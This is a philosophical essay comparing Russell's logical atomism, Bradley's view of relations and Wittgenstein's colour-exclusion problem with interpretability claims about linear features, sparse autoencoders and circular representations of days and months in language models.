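Russell traced the whole theory to one assumption, which he called the axiom of internal relations: "Every relation is grounded in the natures of the related terms." An internal relation is grounded in this way, while an external relation implies no corresponding complexity in its terms. If every relation is internal, each thing's nature reflects its relations to everything else, so complete knowledge of one thing would be knowledge of the universe. Russell concluded that the axiom and Joachim's theory of truth are equivalent. *Bertrand Russell and Harold Joachim* (Griffin, 2007) treats this equivalence as Russell's main argument against Joachim.

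Russell then argues that the axiom implies that only one thing exists. Suppose A and B differ, and their difference consists entirely in their properties. A has the property "different from B", and B has the property "different from A". These two properties must themselves be different, so each needs a further property to distinguish it from the other, and so on. If every difference must rest on properties, there can be no differences, and so only one thing. Idealists try to account for the variety we see with the idea of "identity in difference". Without this idea monists cannot explain the world, which Russell joked "suddenly collapses like an opera-hat". But he points out that the idea requires many partial truths, and strict monism allows only one thing to be true.

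Russell's best-known argument concerns asymmetric relations, which cannot hold in both directions between the same two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two basketball players, Shaquille O'Neal, who is 7 feet 2 inches tall, and Michael Jordan, who is 6 feet 6. There are two ways to try to replace "O'Neal is taller than Jordan" with statements that contain no relation.

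One way to replace the relation "taller than" is to give each man a property of his own. O'Neal has the property of being 86 inches tall, and Jordan has the property of being 78 inches tall. We can't work out from these properties who is taller unless we also know that 86 is greater than 78, and "greater than" is another asymmetric relation. If we try to replace it with properties of the two heights, those properties will need an order as well, so each replacement brings in another asymmetric relation.

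The other way is to assign a property to the whole that the two men form. But O'Neal and Jordan form the same whole as Jordan and O'Neal, so "O'Neal is taller than Jordan" and "Jordan is taller than O'Neal" would assign the same property to the same thing, though one is true and the other false. We could assign the whole the property of containing O'Neal as the taller member, but that brings the relation back in.

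These arguments are good evidence for the weak form of the claim about external relations, that some relations do not reduce to qualities. They do not establish the strong form, that no relation needs anything corresponding to it within its terms. "Taller than" is a counterexample to the strong form, as O'Neal is taller than Jordan in virtue of their heights. Many philosophers now classify it as internal because it holds once the two heights are fixed and adds nothing further to the world. A better example of an external relation is being two feet apart, since two objects can move apart without changing in themselves.

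*The Myth of Relations*, a chapter of *Nature and Necessity*, defends the view that things can be related, and even form an ordered series, without relations existing as entities. But anyone who holds this view must still explain why O'Neal comes before Jordan in order of height.

### Moore and the place of "necessarily"

Another British Idealist, J. M. E. McTaggart, argued more directly that everything depends on everything else. Speaks (2004), in *Logical analysis put to use*, divides the argument into steps. Any change in one object changes every other object's relations. Any change in an object's relations changes its qualities, and any change in its qualities changes its nature. So if one leaf falls, the nature of everything else changes. The step from relations to qualities is the doubtful one. When a boy outgrows his aunt, she becomes shorter than him, but her body has not changed.

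G. E. Moore, who broke with idealism slightly before Russell did, suspected that such arguments depended on a logical mistake. In his 1919 essay *External and Internal Relations*, reprinted in *Philosophical Studies* (Moore, 1922), he, unlike Russell, called a relation internal to a thing if the thing could not have existed without it. *Relations, Internal and External* illustrates the difference between internal and external relations with Maine and a railway car passing through it. If we think that nothing could be Maine unless it lay north of Boston, we are treating that relation as internal to Maine. The car's position is external to the car, because it would be the same car anywhere else.

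The mistake is easy to see with an example. Edward VII was the father of George V. Anyone who was not George's father is therefore not Edward. It is tempting to conclude that Edward would not have been Edward without this son, and that being George's father is therefore part of his nature. If P stands for the property of being George's father, a for Edward, □ for "necessarily" and ¬ for "not", the argument confuses two claims:

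(1) □ [Pa ⊃ ∀x (¬Px ⊃ x ≠ a)]

(2) Pa ⊃ □ [∀x (¬Px ⊃ x ≠ a)]

In (1), "necessarily" covers the whole conditional. The formula means that, necessarily, if Edward is George's father, then anyone who is not George's father is someone other than Edward. The same is true of every property, because nobody can both have a property and lack it. In (2), "necessarily" covers only the second half. The formula means that, since Edward is in fact George's father, nobody could have been Edward without being George's father, so Edward could not have died childless. Only (2) would make the relation internal, and it does not follow from (1) by logic alone.

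Russell had already seen part of this in *Philosophical Essays*. He replied that if A and B are related, the supposition that they are not is false, and anything follows from a falsehood. This answer is unsatisfactory, because we can sensibly ask what would have happened if Edward had had no children. He added, more convincingly, that the argument shows only that whatever lacks the relation is a different thing, not that it has a different nature, and Moore's distinction explains why.

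Moore's analysis removes an argument for internal relations but doesn't prove that there are none. Someone could still believe, as Leibniz did, that every property of a thing is essential to it. Speaks (2007), in *Moore's defense of external relations*, says that Moore thought the doctrine clearly false and aimed to remove whatever plausibility it seemed to have. Moore also accepted that some relations are internal. He thought that a patch of colour that is half red and half yellow could not have existed without its red half, but that the red half could have existed without the yellow one. Here the whole depends on its part, whereas the idealists claimed that the part depends on the whole.

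### What Bradley believed about relations

Russell and Moore wrote as if Bradley thought that all relations were internal, which Candlish and Basile argue is a misreading. Bradley entertained the doctrine in parts of *Appearance and Reality*, but he clearly rejected it later, above all in an essay on relations left unfinished at his death. His considered view was that no relation, internal or external, is ultimately real. By "real" he meant able to exist on its own, as an independent substance. He did not deny that the sugar is next to the cup, only that being next to something is an additional object alongside them.

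The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad mocked Bradley's regress for treating a relation as a piece of string that needed glue at each end, and then more glue to hold the glue. But if Candlish and Basile are right, Bradley treated relations this way to show that doing so leads to absurdity, and Broad was agreeing with his conclusion. Russell also came closer to that conclusion than he acknowledged, since by 1924 he held that symbols for relations have no meaning in isolation.

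On this reading, Russell's argument about "taller than" also fails to refute Bradley. Bradley agreed that relations do not reduce to qualities, and in the unfinished essay he wrote that any relation, asymmetric or not, would be fatal to his monism if it were ultimately real. The main disagreement is therefore about the terms. Russell thought particular things could exist independently, and Bradley thought they could not, any more than relations could. But the regress shows at most that relations are not independent things. Bradley needs his weaker argument, that qualities depend on relations, to support his claim about terms.

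Bradley and Russell argued about this in the journal *Mind* in 1910 and 1911. Bradley asked how Russell could believe in simple terms and external relations and also in complex unities that could not be analysed into them. According to Perovic, Russell answered that complex unities are the only things we can analyse, but that listing the constituents of a complex does not put it back together. Romeo, Juliet and the relation of loving could all exist even if Romeo did not love Juliet. In the fact that Romeo loves Juliet, the relation relates the two people rather than being just another item on a list. Perovic's *Notes to Bradley's Regress* quotes Russell's suspicion that Bradley meant by an external relation "a relation which does not relate". Bradley asked how a relation that relates differs from one that does not, and Russell had no further explanation to give.

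### Whether the regress does any harm

An infinite regress may reveal some other fault in a theory or be a fault in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* explains, but some regresses are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that it is true that it is raining, and so on for ever. This is harmless because the rain makes all these statements true and does not depend on any of them. D. M. Armstrong thought that Bradley's regress could be like this. If the sugar is next to the cup, it also stands in the relation of being next to the cup, and we can list as many further relations as we like without adding anything to the arrangement on the table.

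The regress is harmful if the dependence runs the other way. Suppose the sugar can be next to the cup only if a second relation attaches the first one to them, and the second can do this only with the help of a third, and so on. Each relation then depends on a later one, and there is no last relation to start from. Francesco Orilia accepts such a chain of explanations and argues that we learn something at every step, even though we never reach the end. Anna-Sofia Maurin objects that every step presupposes that some things are already united, so no step explains how they could be.

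Most philosophers have tried to prevent the regress from starting, and Perovic describes several of their proposals. Russell took it as basic that relations relate. Gottlob Frege held that what a predicate stands for is incomplete until an object completes it, so the two fit together without a link. Armstrong and Kenneth Olson took whole facts as basic, such as the fact that the sugar is next to the cup. Each proposal leaves something unexplained, and accepting any of them means conceding that a list of parts does not fully describe what they make up. Russell could easily concede this, because his atomism was based on facts as well as things. But it counts against the view that a complete list of parts is an explanation.

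### Three kinds of holism

Holism about existence is the claim that parts exist only through the whole. The best-known recent version is Jonathan Schaffer's priority monism, defended in *Monism: The Priority of the Whole* (2010). Schaffer accepts that many things exist, but claims that only the universe as a whole is basic and that everything else depends on it, much as we might think that the two halves of a circle depend on the circle.

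One of Schaffer's arguments comes from quantum mechanics. When two particles are entangled, the pair has a definite state that does not follow from the separate states of its members. If the whole universe is entangled, its complete state likewise does not follow from the states of its parts. A pluralist can reply that entanglement is a basic external relation between the particles, which would add to Russell's list of relations without refuting it. Schaffer's other main argument starts from a possibility Russell left open, that analysis might never end. If everything has smaller parts, there are no smallest parts for everything else to be based on, but there could still be a largest whole. This argument assumes that something must be basic. Perovic reports that Ross Cameron shares that intuition but admits it is hard to derive from any deeper principle.

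Even if Schaffer is right, his monism does not support Joachim's theory of truth, because parts can depend on a whole without every statement about them being defective. On Schaffer's view, the players exist and "O'Neal is taller than Jordan" is simply true.

Holism about meaning is the claim that a part has its meaning only through the whole, which philosophers after W. V. Quine have often taken to be an entire language or theory. It can be true where holism about existence is false. The letters g-i-f-t can exist on paper whatever language their readers speak, but they mean "present" in English and "poison" in German.

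Holism about explanation is the claim that we can explain what a part does only through the whole. The stones of an arch, for example, existed before it and could survive its collapse, so they do not depend on it for their existence. But each upper stone would fall without pressure from the others, so we cannot explain why it stays up without describing how the stones hold one another in place.

Russell could accept the example of the arch without changing his view, because he claimed only that things are logically independent and allowed that they affect one another causally. The example of the word also does little to undermine his position, since by 1924 he claimed that only the names of particular things have meaning in isolation. A holist about meaning would contradict him by denying that even those names do, and could deny it without accepting Bradley's Absolute.

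## Which atomist claims the feature assumption shares

Whether interpretability researchers are atomists depends on how strong their claims about features are. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who was then working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, separates three claims that researchers often treat as one.

- The weak hypothesis: networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions.
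- The strong hypothesis: networks represent all the features they use, or the vast majority, as directions.
- The monosemanticity assumption: each of these directions has a single meaning, which a person can grasp by studying that direction alone.

The weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis concern how a network stores features, while the monosemanticity assumption concerns whether people can understand what it stores. The strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption could each be true without the other. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated some internal step, as a program counts passes through a loop, and store the count in a single direction. Nobody could easily work out the direction's meaning from the texts that activate it, because the count corresponds to nothing in those texts. It is also possible that every feature has a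 clear meaning but the network stores many of them in some more complicated form.

Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative, which still seems right. Lee and colleagues list many features that researchers have found as directions, such as the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of places, and several that take other shapes. One type of recurrent network, for example, represents the positions of items in a sequence as concentric layers. A few such cases refute the claim that all features are directions, but not the claim that the vast majority are. As Lee and colleagues point out, almost nothing could refute the weak hypothesis, because it claims only that some features are directions, and a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of them.

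### Who relies on which claim

A researcher who steers a model with one direction needs the weak hypothesis to be true of the feature that direction represents in that model. Using sparse autoencoders requires a little more, namely that many features are directions and that the network stores them in superposition. Smith thinks autoencoders can be useful even if nothing stronger is true.

Researchers do assume more when they score an autoencoder by how many of its latents they can label. A latent that matched the loop counter would lower the score, even though it corresponded exactly to something the network uses. This scoring method therefore assumes monosemanticity.

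The most ambitious plans for features also rely on the strong hypothesis. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that interpretability might support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot establish this, because a model may behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. He suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", so that researchers could cover all of a model's behaviour by checking each feature. Elhage and colleagues had proposed the same plan in 2022. Smith argues that it presupposes the strong hypothesis, because checking every direction would miss anything the network represents in another way. The plan also presupposes the monosemanticity assumption, since nobody can tell whether a feature is safe without understanding it.

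Smith finds the same assumption in estimates of how many features remain undiscovered. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah reported that the 13 million latents of an autoencoder included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude itself also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places in each neighbourhood, he inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features. This follows only if Claude has a separate feature for each place it knows about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can also represent things tacitly. A chess player's knowledge of how a knight moves might consist of skills and habits, without any inner statement of the rule. Smith suggests that networks may hold much of their knowledge this way.

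Olah called his plan "vague" and "highly speculative", and Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out. The claim that the plan fails without this hypothesis is nearly right, but the plan depends more on the list of features being complete than on each feature being a direction. In another of Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah argued that most interpretability research could adapt with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions. Researchers could then check those features too, but they would still miss whatever the network represents tacitly.

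### The seven claims compared

The table compares the three claims about features with the seven atomist claims from Russell and the *Tractatus*. None of the three directly contradicts atomism, but they do not settle most of its claims.

| Atomist claim | Weak hypothesis | Strong hypothesis | Monosemanticity assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | Some parts exist to be found | Strong form, for activations | Left open |
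| 2. Simple units | Left open | Weak form only | Each unit has one meaning |
| 3. One correct analysis | Left open | Suggested, not implied | Left open |
| 4. Atomic facts as the basis | Left open | Close to the strong form | Left open |
| 5. Logical independence | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| 6. External relations | Left open | In tension with the weak form | Left open |
| 7. Meaning in isolation | Left open | Left open | Strong form |

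Smith points out that the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption together imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. This is a stronger claim about analysis than Russell's, since he denied that a complex can be reconstructed from a list of its constituents. A catalogue of features likewise omits how the features in one layer affect those in the next. Researchers who trace circuits study these effects, so their approach is closer to Russell's view than cataloguing features is.

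A direction is simple in the sense that a line through the origin contains no smaller subspace except the origin itself. But every vector is also a sum of other vectors. For example, (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and geometry alone does not determine which description is basic. A geometrically simple direction also need not have a simple meaning. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the various breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler. The hypotheses about directions need only the relative simplicity that Russell accepted in his later work.

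Smith thinks stronger versions of the hypothesis predict that a good enough autoencoder would converge on a set of true features. The claim that all features are directions does not strictly imply this, because two different lists of directions might describe a network equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* treats the belief in "One True Decomposition" as a separate assumption that researchers could drop.

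The closest match is with atomic facts. Suppose it is an atomic fact that a certain feature has a certain strength in a certain activation. If the strong hypothesis is true, everything the network uses in that activation follows from such facts by arithmetic, much as Russell thought that all other truths follow from atomic facts by logic. Russell had to add that these are all the atomic facts there are. Researchers who plan to check every feature must likewise add that their list of features is complete, because "No feature of this model is dangerous" is a general truth. Thirteen million harmless latents establish it only if there are no further features. Researchers have some evidence about completeness, since whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct must come from something missing from its list. But a small reconstruction error does not rule out a rare feature that was inactive in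 all the texts they used.

The hypotheses concern how a network stores features, not which combinations of features can occur, so they leave open whether features are logically independent. Researchers often hope for another kind of independence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes progressively stronger properties that linear features might have. One is disentanglement, which means that the directions are at right angles, so that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Another is decomposability into linearly independent atomic features, which means that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. A space cannot have more linearly independent directions than dimensions, so a network that uses superposition cannot have either property for all its features. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the directions add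 up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two.

The formula for an activation has terms for strengths and directions but none for relations. Two features are still related by the angle between their directions. This is an internal relation in the modern sense, like "taller than", because fixing the directions fixes the angle. Relations between the things a text describes are harder to fit into the formula. If every feature is a property of a whole activation, the strong hypothesis seems to turn these relations into properties of a whole, which is one of the two reductions of "taller than" that Russell rejected.

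The claim that a feature has meaning in isolation comes only from the monosemanticity assumption. By 1924 Russell denied that symbols for qualities have such meaning, and required them to be written with a gap for a name. Features are more like qualities than things, so the claim may seem to go beyond Russell, but a researcher can meet his requirement by labelling a feature "x mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". The more serious question is whether someone can understand that label without understanding the network's other features. Smith doubts it, arguing that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

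### Differences between features and Russell's atoms

The atoms Russell cared most about were particulars, whereas features are properties. In the atomic facts just described, the activation is the particular and the feature is its quality. Russell claimed that a particular might be the whole universe, but a feature could not be, since nothing would be left to have it. The difference is only partial, though, because in Paris in 1911 Russell also counted universals as atoms.

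Features are also contingent, since a network trained on different data would have learned different ones. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on how language models represent relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The models tended to represent a relation linearly when its pairs often occurred together in the training text, but the researchers did not find a linear form when the pairs rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. What a network represents linearly therefore seems to depend on the whole body of text it learned from. Contingent features are unlike the simple objects of the *Tractatus*, which are the same in every possible world, but they are compatible with Russell's view that only observation can show which particulars exist.

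Features also come in degrees, whereas for Russell a patch is either white or not. In the notes from Anthropic, Olah made this part of the meaning of "linear", by which he meant that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity and adding two vectors combines the features. We could still speak of atomic facts by treating each exact strength as a separate quality, but those facts would not be logically independent. A feature cannot have strength 2 and strength 3 in the same activation, so these qualities would exclude each other just as red and blue do.

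Addition is also a very different operation from "and". "Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal" implies that Socrates is mortal, but a sum does not by itself reveal what went into it, as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, which is why sparsity matters so much. Addition does not provide "or", "not" or "if" either. The network can compute these in its next layer, however. Suppose that two features always have strength 0 or 1, and that the network can read both strengths, z₁ and z₂, without error. Then

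ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)

is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so it works as "and". Subtracting the result from 1 gives Russell's p/q, from which he could build every other connective. Networks can therefore carry out the logic of atomism, but they do so in the steps between activations.

Logical atomism is a view about the world, while the hypotheses about features concern how a network stores information. A network could use a separate direction for everything it represents even if Bradley were right that nothing is really separate, so the success or failure of sparse autoencoders is not evidence about whether his Absolute exists. The hypotheses are closer to Russell's ideal language, which has one word for each simple object. The monosemanticity assumption is partly about the world, though, because if each direction stands for one simple concept, there must be simple concepts for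 it to stand for. Smith is unsure that the world divides naturally into them.

### Locke, Hume, Fodor and Barlow

Several other theories divide thought or perception into units, and the feature assumption might actually come from one of them. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke argued that we build all our complex ideas from simple ones, which we get from experience and cannot invent. David Hume adopted this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), giving the colour, taste and smell of an apple as examples of simple qualities.

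Hume's simple perceptions resemble features more closely than Russell's atoms do in two respects. They vary in liveliness, as features vary in strength. Hume also noticed that simple ideas can be more or less alike without sharing a part, as blue is more like green than like scarlet, and the directions that represent features can similarly lie closer together or further apart. But Hume would have regarded the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge as complex, made up of ideas of its colours and shapes, whereas a single latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge.

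Jerry Fodor's atomism about concepts handles this case better. In *Concepts* (1998), Fodor argued that most of the concepts we express with single words have no parts. On his view, the concept of a doorknob gets its meaning from a lawful connection to doorknobs, not from a definition, and someone could in principle have it without having any other particular concept. This is very close to the monosemanticity assumption. The rest of Fodor's theory fits less well. He thought that concepts combine in sentence-like structures, where order matters, whereas features are added together, and the order of addition makes no difference. He also argued for many years that we cannot learn basic concepts, whereas networks learn their features.

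The neuroscientist Horace Barlow has the best claim to be the historical source of the feature assumption. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to earlier work on sparse coding, and from there to Barlow's 1961 hypothesis that brains represent information with sparse, interpretable signals. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which holds that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a few neurons out of a very large number, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for. Rapid firing indicates high certainty that the thing is present. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's activations. The word "atom", which Smith uses for a direction,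 also comes from this technical literature and not from Russell.

Barlow's doctrine includes sparsity, degrees and learning, so it matches features in several ways that Russell's atomism does not. The main change since Barlow is that researchers now look for directions instead of neurons. But Barlow's doctrine is a hypothesis about brains, and it does not settle whether studying a part by itself gives a false picture of that part. Russell and Bradley argued about that question, so their arguments can bear on interpretability research even if no researcher in the field took an idea from either of them. Fodor is at least as relevant as Russell to the narrower question of whether one can understand a label by itself.

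### A provisional classification

The weak hypothesis alone is too modest to count as atomism. Bradley could have accepted it, since he allowed scientists to ignore whatever makes no difference to their results. The strong hypothesis is a form of atomism about how networks store information. It reflects the same confidence in analysis that Russell had and comes close to his view of atomic facts, but it does not require absolute simples or logical independence. The monosemanticity assumption adds the claim that features have meaning in isolation, which makes the combination as much like Fodor's atomism as Russell's. Researchers who want to change one feature at a time also need features to act independently, which Russell never claimed about his atoms.

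Unlike most of what Russell and Bradley disagreed about, these claims have consequences that researchers can test:

- Analysis: replacing an activation with the sum of its known features should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The experiment on GPT-4 described earlier shows that the lists researchers have so far fall well short.
- Relative simplicity: the features should explain and predict the network's behaviour better than arbitrary mixtures of them do.
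- One correct analysis: autoencoders that start from different random seeds should find the same features.
- Meaning in isolation: a label based on the texts that activate a latent should also fit what the latent does in every circuit it belongs to.
- Independent action: changing one feature should have much the same effect whichever other features are active.

If atomic facts are the basis of everything else, a complete list of them should exist. The same claim about a network's features implies that researchers who train larger autoencoders should eventually stop finding new features. Smith would expect some sign of this, such as an abrupt change in the results as the dictionary grows, but in 2024 knew of none, even in toy models. A falling reconstruction error is not enough evidence, because an autoencoder with one latent for every activation in its data could reconstruct them all perfectly.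 In Smith's example, a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features. An autoencoder with too many latents might instead learn the nine coloured shapes, which would hide the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately.

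## Concepts whose values exclude one another

A square cannot be both red and blue all over. In Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, a list of six features omits this constraint, because nothing in the list prevents the features for red and blue from being active together. Wittgenstein met the same problem in the *Tractatus* and eventually gave up the claim that elementary propositions are independent. Researchers have since found that networks often store mutually exclusive values, such as the days of the week, as points on a single shape.

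### Why red excludes blue

Let a be one point in someone's visual field. "a is red" and "a is blue" look too simple to analyse further, yet they cannot both be true. If no elementary proposition can contradict another, they cannot both be elementary. In remark 6.3751 of the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein accepts this and attributes the conflict to "the logical structure of colour", which a fuller analysis would reveal. As a hint, he gives an example from physics, where a particle cannot have two velocities at once. He takes this to mean that it cannot be in two places at once, and so that particles in different places at the same time are different particles.

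Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, objected in a 1923 review that this only moves the difficulty. It seems to be a truth about space, time and matter that nothing can be in two places at once, and the analysis has not yet produced a logical contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein already knew this. He had written in a notebook in 1916 that being in two places at once "does look more like a logical impossibility" than being red and green at once, and he expected further analysis to reveal the contradiction.

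Lugg (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, defends the *Tractatus* by pointing to its earlier remark that a speck in the visual field has a "colour space" around it (2.0131). On his reading, colour works like position, in that a function assigns exactly one value to each point. Lugg thinks that Wittgenstein counted mathematics as part of logic, which would make the conflict a logical one. He adds that Russell had given much the same solution in *The Principles of Mathematics*. This explains the exclusion well, but it does not make the statements independent, since two statements that give a function different values for the same point still cannot both be true.

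Wittgenstein, in *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), stopped looking for a deeper analysis. His examples are qualities that come in degrees, such as brightness. He had once hoped to treat a degree like the contents of a pocket, which we can describe as a penny, a shilling, two keys and nothing else. Let E(b) mean that a thing, E, has one unit of brightness. We might then try to express two units as:

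E(b) & E(b)

But saying the same thing twice adds nothing, so this still gives one unit. If we distinguish the units and write E(b′) & E(b″), we can ask whether something with a single unit has b′ or b″, which is absurd. (Features avoid this problem, because adding a direction to itself gives twice the direction.) Wittgenstein concluded that we cannot analyse statements of degree any further, and that numbers must appear within atomic propositions. For example, he writes a red patch in the visual field as [6–9, 3–8] R, where the numbers are its coordinates.

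Atomic propositions could now exclude one another, though Wittgenstein still denied that they could contradict one another. He compared "Brown now sits in this chair" with "Jones now sits in this chair". Each statement puts someone in a place that has room for only one person. An ordinary truth table for two statements has four lines. For "a is red" and "a is blue", he deleted the first line, where both are true. He blamed our notation for letting us write "a is red and a is blue".

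Lugg doubts that two such crude analyses of brightness could have changed Wittgenstein's mind by themselves. Wittgenstein soon disowned the paper. He had written it for a meeting, but he spoke there about infinity in mathematics instead.

### A whole scale at once

On 25 December 1929, Wittgenstein gave a simpler account in conversation with the philosophers Moritz Schlick and Friedrich Waismann in Vienna. In the *Tractatus* he had compared a proposition to a ruler held against reality. He now preferred to say, as Lugg quotes him, that "a system of propositions is laid against reality like a ruler". Someone who measures a table as 80 centimetres long knows from the same reading that it is not 79 or 81. Similarly, someone who sees that a point is blue knows at once that it is not red, green or yellow. According to Blank's *Wittgenstein on Colors and Internal Relations, 1930–1932*, Wittgenstein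 wrote a week later that the concept of an elementary proposition "now loses all its significance".

Schlick asked whether a person who had spent a whole life in a red room, and had never seen another colour, could know that there must be others. Wittgenstein answered that the number of colours someone has seen does not matter. He said that a person whose language has places for other colours has our whole system, while a person whose language has no such places does not know even red in our sense. This is holism about meaning, but only within one scale, because "red" depends on the other colour words and nothing in the argument makes it depend on words outside that scale, such as the words for days.

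Wittgenstein also asked whether orange is made of red and yellow. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had held that we can represent every colour as a mixture of certain quantities of three basic ones. As Blank reconstructs it, Wittgenstein came to reject this for colours as we see them, because it makes no sense to say that a shade of orange and a shade of purple contain the same amount of red. On his view, calling one shade of orange redder than another means that it is nearer to red on a scale, so an intermediate colour is a position among neighbouring colours rather than a mixture of them.

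The same choice arises for neural networks, and some of the vocabulary is the same. Wittgenstein ascribed a "logical multiplicity" (*Mannigfaltigkeit*) to colours. Blank traces the German word through Helmholtz and Heinrich Hertz to the mathematician Bernhard Riemann, who used it for a system in which a fixed number of measurements identifies each item. In English, mathematicians call such a system a manifold.

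### Days of the week on a circle

The formula of the linear representation hypothesis gives each feature one direction and one strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether some features need several numbers at once. Any list of numbers can look like one feature, so they needed a test for lists that are really several features side by side. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates divide into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

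- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a tells us nothing about b.
- Mixture: the inputs divide into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it either separable into independent parts or a mixture. Latitude and longitude might be separable, for example, and breeds of dog might form a mixture, with one breed present at a time.

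Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly. No city on London's longitude lies as far south as Sydney, so even latitude and longitude are not quite independent. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. They calculate how much information one coordinate gives about the other after rotating the data to minimise that information, and what share of the points fits within a narrow straight band.

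To find candidates, they grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In the language model GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in the larger model Mistral 7B.

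An idealized version of the weekday circle shows why one direction is not enough. Counting Monday as day 0, day k is at angle 2πk/7, so consecutive days are about 51.4 degrees apart. The horizontal coordinate is the cosine of the angle and the vertical coordinate is the sine.

| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
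| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Every day except Monday shares its horizontal coordinate with another day. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, are both at 0.62. The vertical coordinate happens to differ for all seven days, but it puts them in the wrong order, with Monday between Thursday and Friday. It also fails for times between days, since the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday has the same height as Thursday. For the twelve months, both coordinates repeat.

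Arithmetic with days also needs both numbers. If h and v are today's coordinates, tomorrow's horizontal coordinate is 0.62h − 0.78v. This gives −0.22 for Tuesday, which is Wednesday's horizontal coordinate, and 1 for Sunday, which is Monday's. Tuesday and Sunday have the same h, so a rule that used only h would give the same answer for both.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar questions about months. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so finding a shape in a model does not show that the model can use it.

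In the two models that could do the task, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. This is expected if the model works with rotations, but it does not establish that the model applies the rule above.

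### Seven directions or one circle

An atomist could reply that the circle is just seven features in superposition, like the five unrelated features that Elhage and colleagues' toy network arranged as a pentagon. Suppose each day has its own direction, 51.4 degrees from the next. On Tuesday, the linear readout for Tuesday is 1, those for Monday and Wednesday are 0.62, and the rest are negative. Subtracting 0.63 from each readout and setting negative results to zero leaves only Tuesday's above zero. Seven latents, each with a clear label, could therefore identify the day perfectly.

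But this reply does not explain why the models arrange the days in calendar order. If they only had to tell the days apart, any order around the circle would work equally well. The seven labels also leave out the times between the days. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", the activations moved towards Monday and Wednesday respectively. These intermediate times matter for the definition too, because a straight line can pass through two of seven isolated points, which makes them look partly like a mixture, but it covers almost none of a continuous circle.

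Seven latents that can each be on or off have 128 possible combinations, but on the weekday circle at most one of them should be on at a time. Like the notation Wittgenstein complained about, a list of the seven latents allows combinations that can never occur. An interpreter has to add that the latents belong to one scale.

Engels and colleagues found few other such features that they could interpret. They do not know whether few exist, most have more than two dimensions, or their method misses them.

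### Colours, years and temperatures

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied more concepts in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept they took a sentence such as "Today it's 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside", varied the value, and recorded the layer 19 activation at the end of the sentence. About 900 colours formed a paraboloid, a bowl shape, with hue running around it. The days formed a circle again, and 199 years formed a helix. Some concepts curve less, and they list age, temperature and the formality of a text as lines. They admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and partly hope, because nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

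They then steered the model along the shapes. They divided the values of each concept into five to ten ranges, calculated the average activation for each range, and moved in small steps from one average to the next. At each step they recorded the probability the model gave to words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. For temperature and age, a single direction would produce the same result, so those results are not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The days and colours are better evidence because the path has to curve. A straight path across the circle of days would pass through the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

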